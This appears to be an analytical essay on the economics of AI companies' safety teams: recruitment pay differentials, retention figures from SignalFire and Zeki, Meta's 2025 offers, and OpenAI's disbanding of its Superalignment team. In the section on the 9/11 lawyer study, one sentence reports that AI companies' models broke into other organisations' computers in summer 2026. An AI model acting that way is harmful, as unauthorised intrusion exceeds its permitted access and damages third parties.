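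Burbano's explanation of why the messages worked makes her results harder to apply to AI. She asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they interpreted the donations. Those who took them as a sign that the company treated its workers well asked for less money, and feeling good about the company made little difference once she controlled for this. These are only correlations, and she treats them cautiously. But a person doing a 14-cent job for a stranger has no practical remedy if the stranger doesn't pay, and may reasonably look for signs of honesty. An AI researcher with a seven-figure contract may have less need for such signs, because they can hire a lawyer.

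For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs on Craigslist in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people asked for details. The economists randomly varied the wage they offered, between $11 and $15 an hour, and whether they described the company's socially responsible work. Describing it increased applications by about 24%, while raising the wage from $11 to $15 (36%) increased them by about 32%. The description therefore had about three quarters of the effect of the raise, though the economists call the two effects comparable in their abstract. They advertised the work itself as socially oriented, so some applicants may have hoped to help a good cause through their own work. An engineer outside the safety team would not be doing such work.

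Hedblom and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate what kind of worker each advertisement attracted. People who came for the socially responsible job were more productive and more accurate, and each unit of their output cost about 25% less to produce. The company could therefore benefit without paying anyone less. They calculated that a company with at least 411 such workers could profit from spending $1 million a year on social responsibility.

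That is about $2,400 a worker, or 8 to 11% of a full-time year's pay at those wages. For 1,000 AI researchers paid $1.5 million each, the same percentage would be $120 million to $165 million. That would cover around half the cost of the hypothetical $300 million safety team, before counting any other benefit. But the estimate comes from clerks whose typing a website could time and check, and nobody knows whether the percentage would be similar for people who design training runs. AI companies already attract exceptionally able and hard-working applicants, so there may be much less room for improvement.

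John List, one of the three economists, also found the opposite effect on behaviour in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. He and Momeni employed more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them shirked their main duties once the employer introduced social responsibility. This fits what psychologists call moral licensing, where doing something good makes people feel entitled to do something bad. By contrast, Hedblom and colleagues found that reminding existing workers of the company's good works made them work faster and take fewer breaks. So even in simple clerical jobs, social responsibility could make a company's existing workers behave better or worse.

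Moral licensing could make researchers at an AI company less careful. A capability researcher who knows that a respected team is working on safety may feel freer to skip a tedious check. The company would then save money on the researcher's pay but get less careful work than its reputation had led it to expect. The harm might be greatest where the safety team is most reassuring, though nobody has shown that this happens at AI companies.

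It isn't clear whether the effect on pay should be larger or smaller for people who earn millions. Someone who is already rich can more easily accept less pay for a cause. But a 10% cut to $1.5 million is $150,000 a year, and the researcher could instead take the better-paid job and donate that money to a safety charity. Besley and Ghatak thought donating was a poor substitute for working toward a cause, partly because people want to be personally involved. That applies to an alignment researcher but hardly to an engineer who makes models faster, though few engineers seem to reason this way.

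The workers in the experiments also knew little about the employer beyond what it told them, whereas a researcher with a job offer can look into the safety team before accepting. An impressive team could therefore have a larger effect than a message about donations, and a neglected one could deter candidates.

### Should believers cost more or less?

People who follow these companies disagree about whether Anthropic should pay less than OpenAI for similar staff. The simple argument for paying less is that people who care about safety will accept lower pay to work there. Anthropic is often compared to SpaceX, whose engineers are said to put up with hard conditions because they want to go to Mars.

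On the other hand, if Anthropic hires only people who are both brilliant and worried about AI, it is choosing from a smaller pool and should have to pay more. These people may also work harder, which would make them worth more to the company. Both effects could offset the pay discount. They are unlikely to cancel it exactly, but a partial offset would leave a pay difference between the two companies small enough for outsiders to miss.

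A small pool of safety-motivated researchers raises pay when several employers compete for them, but it matters much less when they strongly prefer one company, so the pool argument is weaker than it looks. SpaceX doesn't have to pay a premium to hire people who are enthusiastic about Mars, because they have few other places to go. Anthropic was in a similar position for as long as it was the obvious destination for researchers worried about AI safety. But a worried researcher who is also brilliant at training models will have offers from all the AI companies, including Meta, which will hire her despite her worries.

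The claim about hard work is also doubtful. Everyone these companies hire is already highly motivated, if only by ambition, so believing in the mission may not make them work much longer. It could do more to improve work that managers can't easily measure, since conscience, in Brekke and Nyborg's terms, is most valuable when supervision is poor. An employee who cares about the mission is more likely to object to a bad plan than one who cares only about promotion, who has reason to agree with the boss and chase whatever the company measures.

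Equal pay at the two companies would therefore prove very little. It could mean that no researcher would accept lower pay to work on safety, or that safety-motivated researchers would but the company has grown too large to take advantage of it.

### What AI companies' own hiring shows

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in July 2025 that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted. But SignalFire wrote the article with Nick Lewis, who ran Anthropic's recruiting for sales and related jobs, and gave no acceptance rates for other AI laboratories. SignalFire and Lewis credit the company's mission above all, and mention the alignment team only in passing, as one that occasionally hires exceptional people early in their careers.

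A company can also raise its acceptance rate by choosing carefully who gets an offer. Anthropic rejects candidates who seem lukewarm about its mission, and they are presumably the most likely to decline. If it made them offers too, its acceptance rate would fall even though the company was just as attractive to candidates.

The article gives less attention to its most informative number, a 95% acceptance rate for "go-to-market" jobs, which include sales. If alignment research were the main attraction, researchers would probably respond to it more strongly than salespeople, who are less likely to read the papers. Salespeople may have fewer rival offers, but the figure suggests that something other than the safety team attracts people to Anthropic, such as its mission, its growth or its shares.

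A high acceptance rate doesn't save much money by itself either. To fill 1,000 technical posts, a company with an 88% rate must make 1,136 offers, and one with an 80% rate must make 1,250. If each offer costs $50,000 in interviewing and administration, which is a generous guess, the difference is less than $6 million. Most of the value must come from who accepts and how much they are paid, and SignalFire reported neither. It still concluded that mission and culture are stronger than pay alone.

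A year earlier, the press had begun to describe safety as an advantage in hiring. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, a newsletter for *Fortune*, Lazzaro (2024) wrote that a company's safety record might become increasingly important in the competition for staff, and named Anthropic as the main beneficiary so far. Her evidence was a series of resignations from OpenAI and the move of Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's long-term safety team, to nearly the same job at Anthropic. She gave no hiring figures. Leike's decision is also a poor guide to how other employees choose, because his own job was leading safety research.

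Lazzaro made a better point about engineers in general, who may avoid a company they consider reckless because they fear being blamed for what it builds. This reason is selfish as well as moral, so it could influence people who have no interest in alignment research. She also mentioned that OpenAI had made employees sign strict agreements limiting what they could say about the company. This suggests a more plausible version of Burbano's explanation. Researchers don't need to worry about being paid, but they may well wonder how a company will treat them after they leave.

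Surveys of AI researchers show considerable sympathy for safety but provide little information about pay. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported a similar result in 2021, based on a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers. Their respondents had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, but low trust in Facebook.

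Researchers can tell a survey that safety matters without giving anything up. Their low trust in Facebook, now Meta, is more interesting, because the company had by then built one of the world's leading AI laboratories, partly by letting its scientists publish freely. Either the researchers it hired trusted it more than others in the field did, or they distrusted it and joined anyway. To learn how much researchers value safety, a survey would have to make them choose between jobs that differ in both pay and safety research.

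### A team, a mission or the shares

Anthropic has a safety team, a mission that mentions safety, and shares that have risen very fast. Any of these could persuade someone to join, and most recruits presumably know about all three, so it is hard to separate their effects.

The shares can make a good financial decision look like a sacrifice. Suppose a researcher turns down $1.5 million in cash from Meta and accepts $1 million from Anthropic, half of it in shares. If she expects the shares to triple, she values Anthropic's offer at $2 million and has chosen the better-paid job, even though she appears to have given up $500,000 for her principles. Such an expectation was realistic. Anthropic's announced valuation nearly tripled from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September. SignalFire published its acceptance rate between the two announcements.

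Recruits themselves may not know which of these led them to join. People prefer to say they joined for the mission, and after a few months among colleagues who say the same, they may sincerely believe it. Their employer also has a strong incentive to repeat that explanation.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could help separate the causes. Once the shares are trading, everyone can see what an offer is worth that day, and the chance of tripling one's money in six months will probably shrink. If as many people still accept offers for no more pay, the prospect of quick riches can't have been the main attraction. The comparison won't be perfect, because a public company may also attract more cautious people and lose some who liked working at a start-up.

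It is harder to separate the effect of the safety team from that of the mission. A company could copy the design that Hedblom and colleagues used and randomly vary its job advertisements to describe only the work, the mission, or both the mission and the alignment research. Comparing applications for engineering jobs would show whether the research adds to the mission's appeal. This would cost very little, and a company that wanted its safety team mainly for recruitment would have good reason to try it. But it would measure only the effect of mentioning the team, and most applicants to Anthropic have already heard of its safety research.

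Recruiters could also learn from what candidates ask for besides money, such as a larger alignment team or protection for whistleblowers, and from the reasons they give for turning down offers. If engineers regularly asked for a stronger safety team and accepted less pay when they got it, the company would directly observe a compensating differential. AI companies must have many records of these negotiations and refusals, but they have no obvious reason to publish them.

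### Did Meta and xAI have to pay more?

If researchers value safety work, companies that do little of it should have to pay more for the same people. Meta's enormous offers in 2025 seem to fit this prediction, but any company in Meta's position would have had to pay a great deal, however good its safety research was. Meta had fallen behind its rivals and wanted to catch up quickly, it had advertising profits to spend, and it was trying to hire people who would leave valuable shares behind if they moved.

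Very high pay for AI researchers also began before those offers. In May 2024, Lazzaro wrote of packages reported to reach $10 million, and of big technology companies attracting experts with access to scarce chips. A researcher might accept lower pay in return for that access. Meta had plenty of chips, so on that count it should have been able to pay less than a smaller laboratory. xAI, Musk's company, is harder to judge because, like Anthropic, it could offer shares in a fast-growing private business. A comparison of salaries would leave out much of what its recruits hoped to earn.

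Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what Anthropic, Meta and xAI offered the same people at the same time, with shares valued the same way. This would apply Stern's comparison to AI and be far more convincing than a few spectacular offers reported in newspapers. It would still miss the researchers who feel most strongly, because someone who would never work at xAI doesn't apply there and has no xAI offer to compare. The extra pay needed to change that person's mind may be the largest compensating differential.

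## Keeping staff, and what happened when teams were closed

If a safety team makes people less likely to leave, the company saves money on each departure it avoids. This saving doesn't depend on whether anyone accepted lower pay to join.

### What a departure costs

Research programmes depend on trust and on knowledge that a team builds up over years. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes interrupted projects, unsettled colleagues and companies that pay repeatedly to recruit the same small circle of people. A researcher who leaves often joins one of a handful of rivals, so the company's loss also helps a competitor.

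Counteroffers suggest how much AI companies think a departure costs them. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cites reports that OpenAI offered some staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra shares, to stop them joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI presumably expected to lose more than that if they left. But such offers go to a few stars, and the $3 million per departure in the earlier worked example may be more accurate for an ordinary researcher.

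Departures can also cause more departures. Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data tracks AI researchers, said that people who left Google DeepMind to start companies were taking friends with them (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). If every four departures lead to one more, and those lead to others at the same rate, a team that directly prevents 30 departures prevents 40 in all.

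### Who stays because of a safety team?

Alignment researchers are more likely to stay at a company that lets them do alignment research, but this saves the company very little. It wouldn't have hired most of them without an alignment team, so it wouldn't need to replace them if it had no such team. The exceptions are people who could also build models, such as an engineer who spends two years on alignment and then goes back to training models.

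The larger savings would have to come from keeping staff outside the team. An engineer who is uneasy about her own work may feel better knowing that colleagues are studying the dangers, or may hope to join them. She may also judge management's honesty by how it treats the team. If executives promised the team computing power and didn't deliver it, she may question their promises to her.

### Social programmes and turnover

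Nobody has published a study of safety teams and turnover, but management researchers have studied programmes that let employees do socially useful work. Bode, Singh and Rogan (2015), in *Corporate social initiatives and employee retention*, examined more than six years of staff records from a global consulting firm. The firm ran projects for charities and development organisations at reduced fees. Consultants took a temporary pay cut to join these projects, yet there was a long waiting list. Among 10,634 employees, those who had taken part were up to 32% less likely to leave.

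Volunteers for such projects may differ from other staff, so Bode and colleagues compared participants with non-participants matched on characteristics such as age, gender and time at the firm. They also had survey data showing that the consultants keenest on the projects were more likely than others to be thinking of leaving. This suggests that the projects changed people's minds and didn't simply attract loyal staff. Still, consultants who have already decided to resign soon are unlikely to join a waiting list, and matching on such characteristics can't remove that difference.

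*Corporate Social Initiatives Facilitate Employee Retention* (2016), a summary of this work, reports that projects shorter than six months kept more people than longer ones did. Among consultants who went to distant emerging markets, the retention benefit disappeared. Some had lost touch with their commercial colleagues and struggled to return to normal work. An AI company that lent engineers to its alignment team might have the same trouble getting them back.

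For AI companies, the study's main weakness is that it compared participants with their own colleagues. If the projects had also made everyone else at the firm prouder and more loyal, both groups would have stayed longer and the comparison would not have shown it. The study therefore supports letting engineers do some safety work themselves, but it doesn't show whether just knowing that the work exists affects how long engineers stay.

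The best evidence of cause and effect comes from an experiment at a large Latin American bank, reported in *The Effects of a Short-Term Corporate Social Impact Activity on Employee Turnover* (Portocarrero and Burbano, 2024). The bank randomly chose 158 of 221 new employees to spend an extra day of induction coaching pupils at a poor local high school, while the other 63 worked as usual. Ten months later, 20.9% of the chosen group had left, compared with 34.9% of the rest.

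The paper reports that the chosen employees were about 50% less likely to leave, but that figure is the reduction in the odds of leaving; the share who left fell by 40%. The estimate is also imprecise. If the control group had left at the same rate as the chosen employees, about 13 of its members would have gone instead of 22, so the result depends on nine people. Only 91 of the 158 chosen employees attended. If the invitation alone did nothing, one day of coaching must have cut the departure rate among those who attended by about 24 percentage points, which is hard to believe. Spending a day with other new recruits might also have persuaded some to stay, even without the pupils.

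Surveys two weeks later suggested that the day worked more by making employees think the bank treated people fairly than by making them identify with it. This fits Burbano's earlier finding that online workers read a company's donations as a sign of how it would treat them. The surveys also asked employees whether they meant to stay, but their answers only weakly predicted whether they did. An AI company that asks its staff whether the alignment team makes them want to stay should expect equally unreliable answers.

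The study whose setting best resembles the market for AI researchers is less encouraging. *When Does Corporate Social Responsibility Reduce Employee Turnover?* (Carnahan, Kryscynski and Olson, 2017) followed lawyers at large law firms. Firms that did more social good lost somewhat fewer lawyers to new firms and other occupations but, to the researchers' surprise, more to established rivals. The researchers explain the first result by suggesting that people who join a start-up or change occupation are often looking for more meaningful work, which a socially responsible firm already offers, while lawyers who move to another big firm usually want something else.

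Most departures that worry AI companies are moves to established rivals. On this evidence, a safety team would do more to keep an engineer from leaving to start a charity than to keep her from joining Meta. A move from OpenAI to Anthropic could be either kind, because Anthropic is an established rival that people also join for its mission.

Carnahan and colleagues also studied job changes among lawyers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Public Affairs Council's *Corporate Responsibility Benefits Continue to Build* reports that lawyers born in New York, whom the attacks probably affected more, were 30% more likely than colleagues born elsewhere to change jobs or leave the profession. The gap was much smaller at firms that did more free legal work. A social programme may therefore do little to keep staff until something makes them question the purpose of their work. AI companies had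 several such moments in the summer of 2026, when their own models broke into other organisations' computers.

*Corporate social responsibility and labor turnover* compared 84 companies from *Fortune*'s list of the best employers. Those with a reputation for social responsibility had annual quit rates 25 to 30% lower than the others. But a well-run company may treat both its staff and the community well, so this correlation adds little to the bank's experiment.

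### Anthropic's 80%

The most quoted retention figures for AI companies come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025): 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. Articles that repeat these numbers disagree about what they measure. According to SignalFire, 80% of the employees Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, specifies people hired between 2021 and early 2023, which is compatible with SignalFire's definition. Nolan described it as the rate for employees hired over the last two years, which is a different measure.

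The difference matters because many people hired in the past two years joined only a few months ago and have barely had time to leave. Suppose a company hires steadily and staff leave at a constant rate. If 80% of the people it hired in the past two years are still there, only about 63% of recruits will complete two years. So if Nolan's description were right, Anthropic's two-year retention would be no better than Meta's is under SignalFire's description. SignalFire's own wording should take precedence, and The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reads it the same way.

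If the figures are right, Anthropic's 80% retention over two years means it loses about 11% of its staff a year, while OpenAI's 67% means it loses about 18%. A company with 1,000 researchers would lose 75 fewer each year at Anthropic's rate than at OpenAI's, saving $225 million at $3 million per departure. The worked example assumed that a safety team prevented 30 departures, so the team would have to account for 40% of this gap. The rest could come from Anthropic's shares, its models or its managers.

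SignalFire attributes Anthropic's lead to an unusual culture, autonomy for researchers, flexible work and Claude's popularity among programmers. It doesn't mention safety research. Nolan added Anthropic's commitment to safety as a reason, giving Jan Leike's move from OpenAI as an example.

SignalFire's figures have several weaknesses. They come from LinkedIn profiles, which can be out of date. Jackson mentions two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing their public profiles, so a count of profiles would still place both at Anthropic. The figure for Meta covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI laboratory separately, and Meta dismissed more than 20,000 people in 2022 and 2023. Its 64% is therefore very weak evidence of whether AI researchers wanted to stay. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

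Anthropic's lead over ordinary employers may also be smaller than it looks. SignalFire (2026) found that about 9% of engineers at large technology companies leave each year. At that rate, 83% would still be there after two years, slightly more than Anthropic's 80%. The comparison is rough, because new recruits leave more often than established staff and Anthropic's figure covers all its jobs, not just engineering, but it suggests that a company can reach 80% without a mission.

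### Why DeepMind nearly tied

A safety mission does not easily explain DeepMind's 78% retention rate. DeepMind had safety researchers too, but it belonged to Google, which was not founded to make AI safe.

The two-point gap may be chance. Anthropic was small when it hired the people in SignalFire's sample, and if there were 150 of them, two percentage points would be three people.

DeepMind also reportedly enforced noncompete agreements that kept some researchers away from rivals for six to 12 months on full pay. A researcher who resigned after 20 months might still appear on LinkedIn as an employee after 24. If every leaver served six months, DeepMind's 78% would reflect decisions made in the first 18 months, and the fair comparison with Anthropic's 80% would be about 72%. That is the largest correction six-month agreements could justify, since they covered only some researchers.

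DeepMind may also have kept people by letting them do open-ended science. A former engineer told Nolan that those who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory and then had to build products for Google. In 2025 DeepMind reportedly tightened its rules on publishing and delayed some sensitive papers by six months. According to Zeki's figures, in the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, and by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only two.

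This gives some support to the idea that research without a product keeps staff, but these people missed their own research rather than someone else's work on safety. Current and former staff also blamed rivals' cash offers, low morale and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta. Meta's share is hard to explain if they were looking for a company that took safety seriously.

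### Eight to one

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. It didn't say whether it had adjusted these ratios for company size, though it said it expected some imbalance because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

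An invented example shows how much the adjustment matters. A large company has 3,000 engineers and hires 2,000 more in a year, while a small one has 600 and hires 1,000. That year, 80 engineers move from the large company to the small one and 10 move the other way.

| What the ratio compares | Large to small | Small to large | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who moved | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |
| Movers as a share of the company they left | 2.7% | 1.7% | 1.6 to 1 |
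| That share for every 1,000 jobs the other company filled | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.2 to 1 |

The large company had five times as many people who could leave, which explains most of the imbalance. But the small company's engineers had twice as many jobs to move to, and adjusting for that restores some of it. The last line is the fairest measure of what engineers prefer, and it still shows a preference for the small company.

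SignalFire's phrase "more likely" could also mean that it had already divided by company size. With these invented sizes, an eight-to-one ratio per person would mean 40 people moving to the small company for each one who moved back. Engineers probably preferred Anthropic to OpenAI in 2025, but we can't tell by how much without the underlying counts.

### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began personally approaching researchers to staff a new laboratory. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition that year pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff. He said on a podcast that it would be unfair to pay one person ten times more than an equally talented colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick them, and that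 some of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg".

Jackson names only the two engineers who reportedly left. Amodei said Meta was trying to buy belief in the mission, which money can't buy. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that none of his best people had accepted Meta's offers, though he admitted that a few great ones had. Executives have good reason to make such claims, and they can always say that anyone who left was not among the best.

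Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) estimated that $100,000 of Anthropic shares from 2023 were worth about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before dilution and limits on selling. The company's valuation was about $170 billion at the time of Meta's offers and close to $1 trillion a year later. An engineer who gave up $5 million in unvested shares to join Meta would have missed out on about $29 million. Nobody could be sure of that in 2025, but staff at a fast-growing company may well have expected something like it.

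Start-ups that gave staff fewer reasons to stay did worse at keeping them. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost 13 of its first 42 staff in just over a year, according to Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*. Several left around the time their first shares vested. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta in June 2025, as Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports. Meta had earlier tried and failed to buy the company. One executive's departure proves little, but it shows that a safety mission doesn't stop everyone from leaving for Meta.

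High pay didn't keep all of Meta's recruits either, and by July 2026 several of the expensive ones had left, some for OpenAI. A source told Axios that Amodei worried people were now joining Anthropic for the money. If he is right, how long the staff hired before 2023 have stayed is a poor guide to how long recent recruits will stay.

### The search for newer figures

SignalFire's 2026 report doesn't give retention for individual AI companies, so the firm's 2025 figures are still the latest of their kind. Other counts compare how many people a company hires with how many it loses. These counts rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in the same order, but their results mostly differ otherwise.

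| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired for each one lost, summer 2025 (SignalFire) | Researchers and engineers hired for each one lost, 2025 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |
| DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

The middle column, from OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, is hard to reconcile with the first. A company that loses 11% of its staff a year and hires 2.68 people for each one it loses grows by only about 20% a year. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by 152% a year. At that pace and SignalFire's retention rate, Anthropic would hire about nine people for each one who left.

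Hiring ratios make fast-growing companies look better at keeping staff than they are. Zeki's ratio is almost four times higher for Anthropic than for OpenAI, whose technical staff grew by 97% a year. Combining each company's growth with its ratio gives a rough departure rate of 4% a year at Anthropic and 14% at OpenAI. OpenAI's rate is still more than three times Anthropic's, so growth doesn't explain most of the gap. But the growth rates are averages over several years while the ratios are for 2025, and many of Anthropic's staff were too new to have received their first shares.

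Growth can also make a company look bad at keeping staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months. A staff that grows by 152% a year doubles every nine months, so half of it would be that new even if nobody had ever left.

### The Superalignment team

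If a company closed a safety team and changed nothing else, the results would show what the team had added. OpenAI came closest to doing this in May 2024.

OpenAI had announced the team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), giving it four years to find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike were to lead it, with 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured so far. The announcement also invited machine-learning researchers and engineers to apply. Leike said that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). OpenAI was therefore mostly enlarging and renaming an existing team.

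The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had already secured, spread over four years, rather than 20% of all the compute it would use. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, the team would get 20, or five a year. If OpenAI then used 25 units in the first year and 200 in the fourth, the team's share would fall from 20% to 2.5%.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the computing power it was promised. Its compute apparently came from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter. One of them said nobody had explained how to count the 20%, so it might have meant equal shares each year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, according to reports that Quartz summarised. These sources were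 anonymous, and OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Quartz.

One would expect a company that wanted a safety team mainly for recruitment to promise it generous resources in public and then give it a small budget. The same thing would also happen at a company that meant its promise but found, after ChatGPT's success, that it needed all its chips to serve customers. In either case, the team's own members were best placed to notice the gap.

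Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that he had disagreed for some time with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities" and had reached a "breaking point", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He also complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". Anthropic soon hired him.

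Other safety researchers left too. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) had gone by August 2024. SignalFire's figures suggest that OpenAI ordinarily lost about 18% of its staff a year. If the safety researchers left over roughly a year, they went at more than twice that rate. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI, and a count by someone outside the company may miss people who changed jobs within it, but his estimate would have to be far too high for the losses to be normal.

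This is good evidence that safety researchers leave when their employer neglects safety research. But their departures are a poor measure of the indirect payoff, because OpenAI had chosen to do less of their work and didn't need to replace them all. The closure cost OpenAI a lot of money only if engineers and capability researchers also left, or if fewer of them joined.

The order of events makes even this hard to judge. The leaders resigned before the team closed, so the closure can't have caused their departure, although the missing compute may have. Six months earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, with Sutskever's support, and then reinstated him. Staff who left in mid-2024 may have been reacting to that dispute, to OpenAI's strict exit agreements or to offers from rivals. OpenAI also continued other safety work, so its engineers were still at a company that did some.

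If Jackson has the dates right, most of the period covered by SignalFire's 67% for OpenAI came before the Superalignment team closed, so the figure can't settle how much damage the closure did. Somebody who joined in the first half of 2021 had completed two years before OpenAI announced the team, and somebody who joined in early 2023 had been there for more than a year when it closed.

OpenAI didn't run short of staff afterwards. In 2025 it hired 5.7 researchers and engineers for every one it lost. In January 2026 it rehired three researchers from Thinking Machines, including two of that company's co-founders (Renbarger and Weber, 2026, *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*). In June it hired Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models. If closing a famous safety team deterred capability researchers, the effect was too small to stop one of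 the fastest expansions in the industry.

Closing the team could still have been expensive. OpenAI might have grown faster if it had kept the team, or paid less for the people it got. Its large retention bonuses show that it was worried about losing staff, including to a safety-minded start-up run by the team's former leader. If the closure led 20 valuable engineers to leave over two years, and losing each one cost $3 million, the total was $60 million, and nobody outside the company would have noticed.

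Employment records could narrow this down. A researcher could count how many OpenAI engineers who had never worked on safety left each month before and after May 2024, and compare that with departures among similar engineers at DeepMind over the same months. A sudden rise at OpenAI alone would suggest that what happened to the team mattered to people outside it. SignalFire and Zeki already track individual careers, so either could probably try this.

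### Other closures

OpenAI later closed two smaller groups. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Mission Alignment reportedly closed in February 2026, and its members moved to other work at the company. Neither group mainly did long-term technical research, and both were too small for their closure to show up in company-wide figures.

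DeepMind's AlphaFold is a comparison from outside safety research. Work on the system, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a share of a Nobel Prize and was the kind of science that had made people want to join DeepMind. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original paper's authors during the previous year, many of them to projects connected with Gemini. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 authors had left. John Jumper, who shared the prize, went to Anthropic in June, and two more authors followed him.

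Thirteen departures out of 29 in the five years since the paper came out in 2021 amount to about 11% a year, which is almost exactly DeepMind's ordinary rate according to SignalFire. The recent departures may have come in a rush after the reassignments, and losing a Nobel laureate is a bigger loss than losing an average engineer. Still, the total gives no sign that breaking up the research team drove out more people than usual. Kokotajlo's estimate that half a team left OpenAI also means little without the number of months it took.

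### When staff leave loudly or stay and organise

People who join a company for its safety mission may put up with lower pay and ignore recruiters, but they also have a reason to leave that other staff lack. Suppose 10% of ordinary researchers leave each year, while 5% of those who care about safety leave in a normal year and 40% leave in a year when they think the company has betrayed its principles. If such years come more often than one in seven, the company loses, on average, a larger share of the researchers who care about safety than of the others.

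They also tend to explain themselves in public. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reported his departure and that of Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans. Sharma didn't say exactly why he was leaving, but a safety job at the company best known for safety evidently wasn't enough to keep him.

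When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, several colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns and stayed. Each would count as a success in a retention figure, and some may have stayed because they thought they could do more good inside the company. Anthropic kept their skills, but any customer or official could read their criticism.

Staff have also organised across companies. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, according to Curi. She says a small group of researchers have skills so scarce that executives have to listen to them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group, which some researchers had criticised in public. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers whose rules it had once resisted. OpenAI has since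 backed bills in Illinois and California.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different account, saying that the company's policies follow from what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources say executives were also responding to public hostility and safety incidents. Researchers who take credit for a policy change may be exaggerating their role. Their influence also has limits. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

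One of OpenAI's investors told Axios that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This is close to the argument that safety research pays companies back indirectly, and the investor would lose money by being wrong. But the researchers in Curi's account used their leverage to change how companies deal with governments and how fast they build, so a chief executive could meet all their demands without hiring any alignment theorists.

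## Standing with governments and regulators

Regulatory standing is how favourably governments treat a company in access, procurement, rule-making and enforcement. The worked example reduced it to one figure, the chance of a $5 billion loss, but a company can have good standing with one part of a government and poor standing with another. In September 2026, Anthropic signed a safety accord at the White House four days after a court let the Pentagon continue barring the company's products.

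### Four things to gain

Safety research might get a company a hearing when officials write rules. Officials who have never trained a model need advice from people who have, and a safety team can give it without seeming to sell anything. The team can also supply methods. If it develops a test for whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a government institute adopts that test, the company has helped decide what counts as dangerous and already knows how its own models score.

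Safety research might also help a company win government contracts. A department buying a chatbot can compare prices and speeds but can't easily check how a model will behave in a crisis. Published research on odd behaviour may persuade the department that the supplier has at least looked for it.

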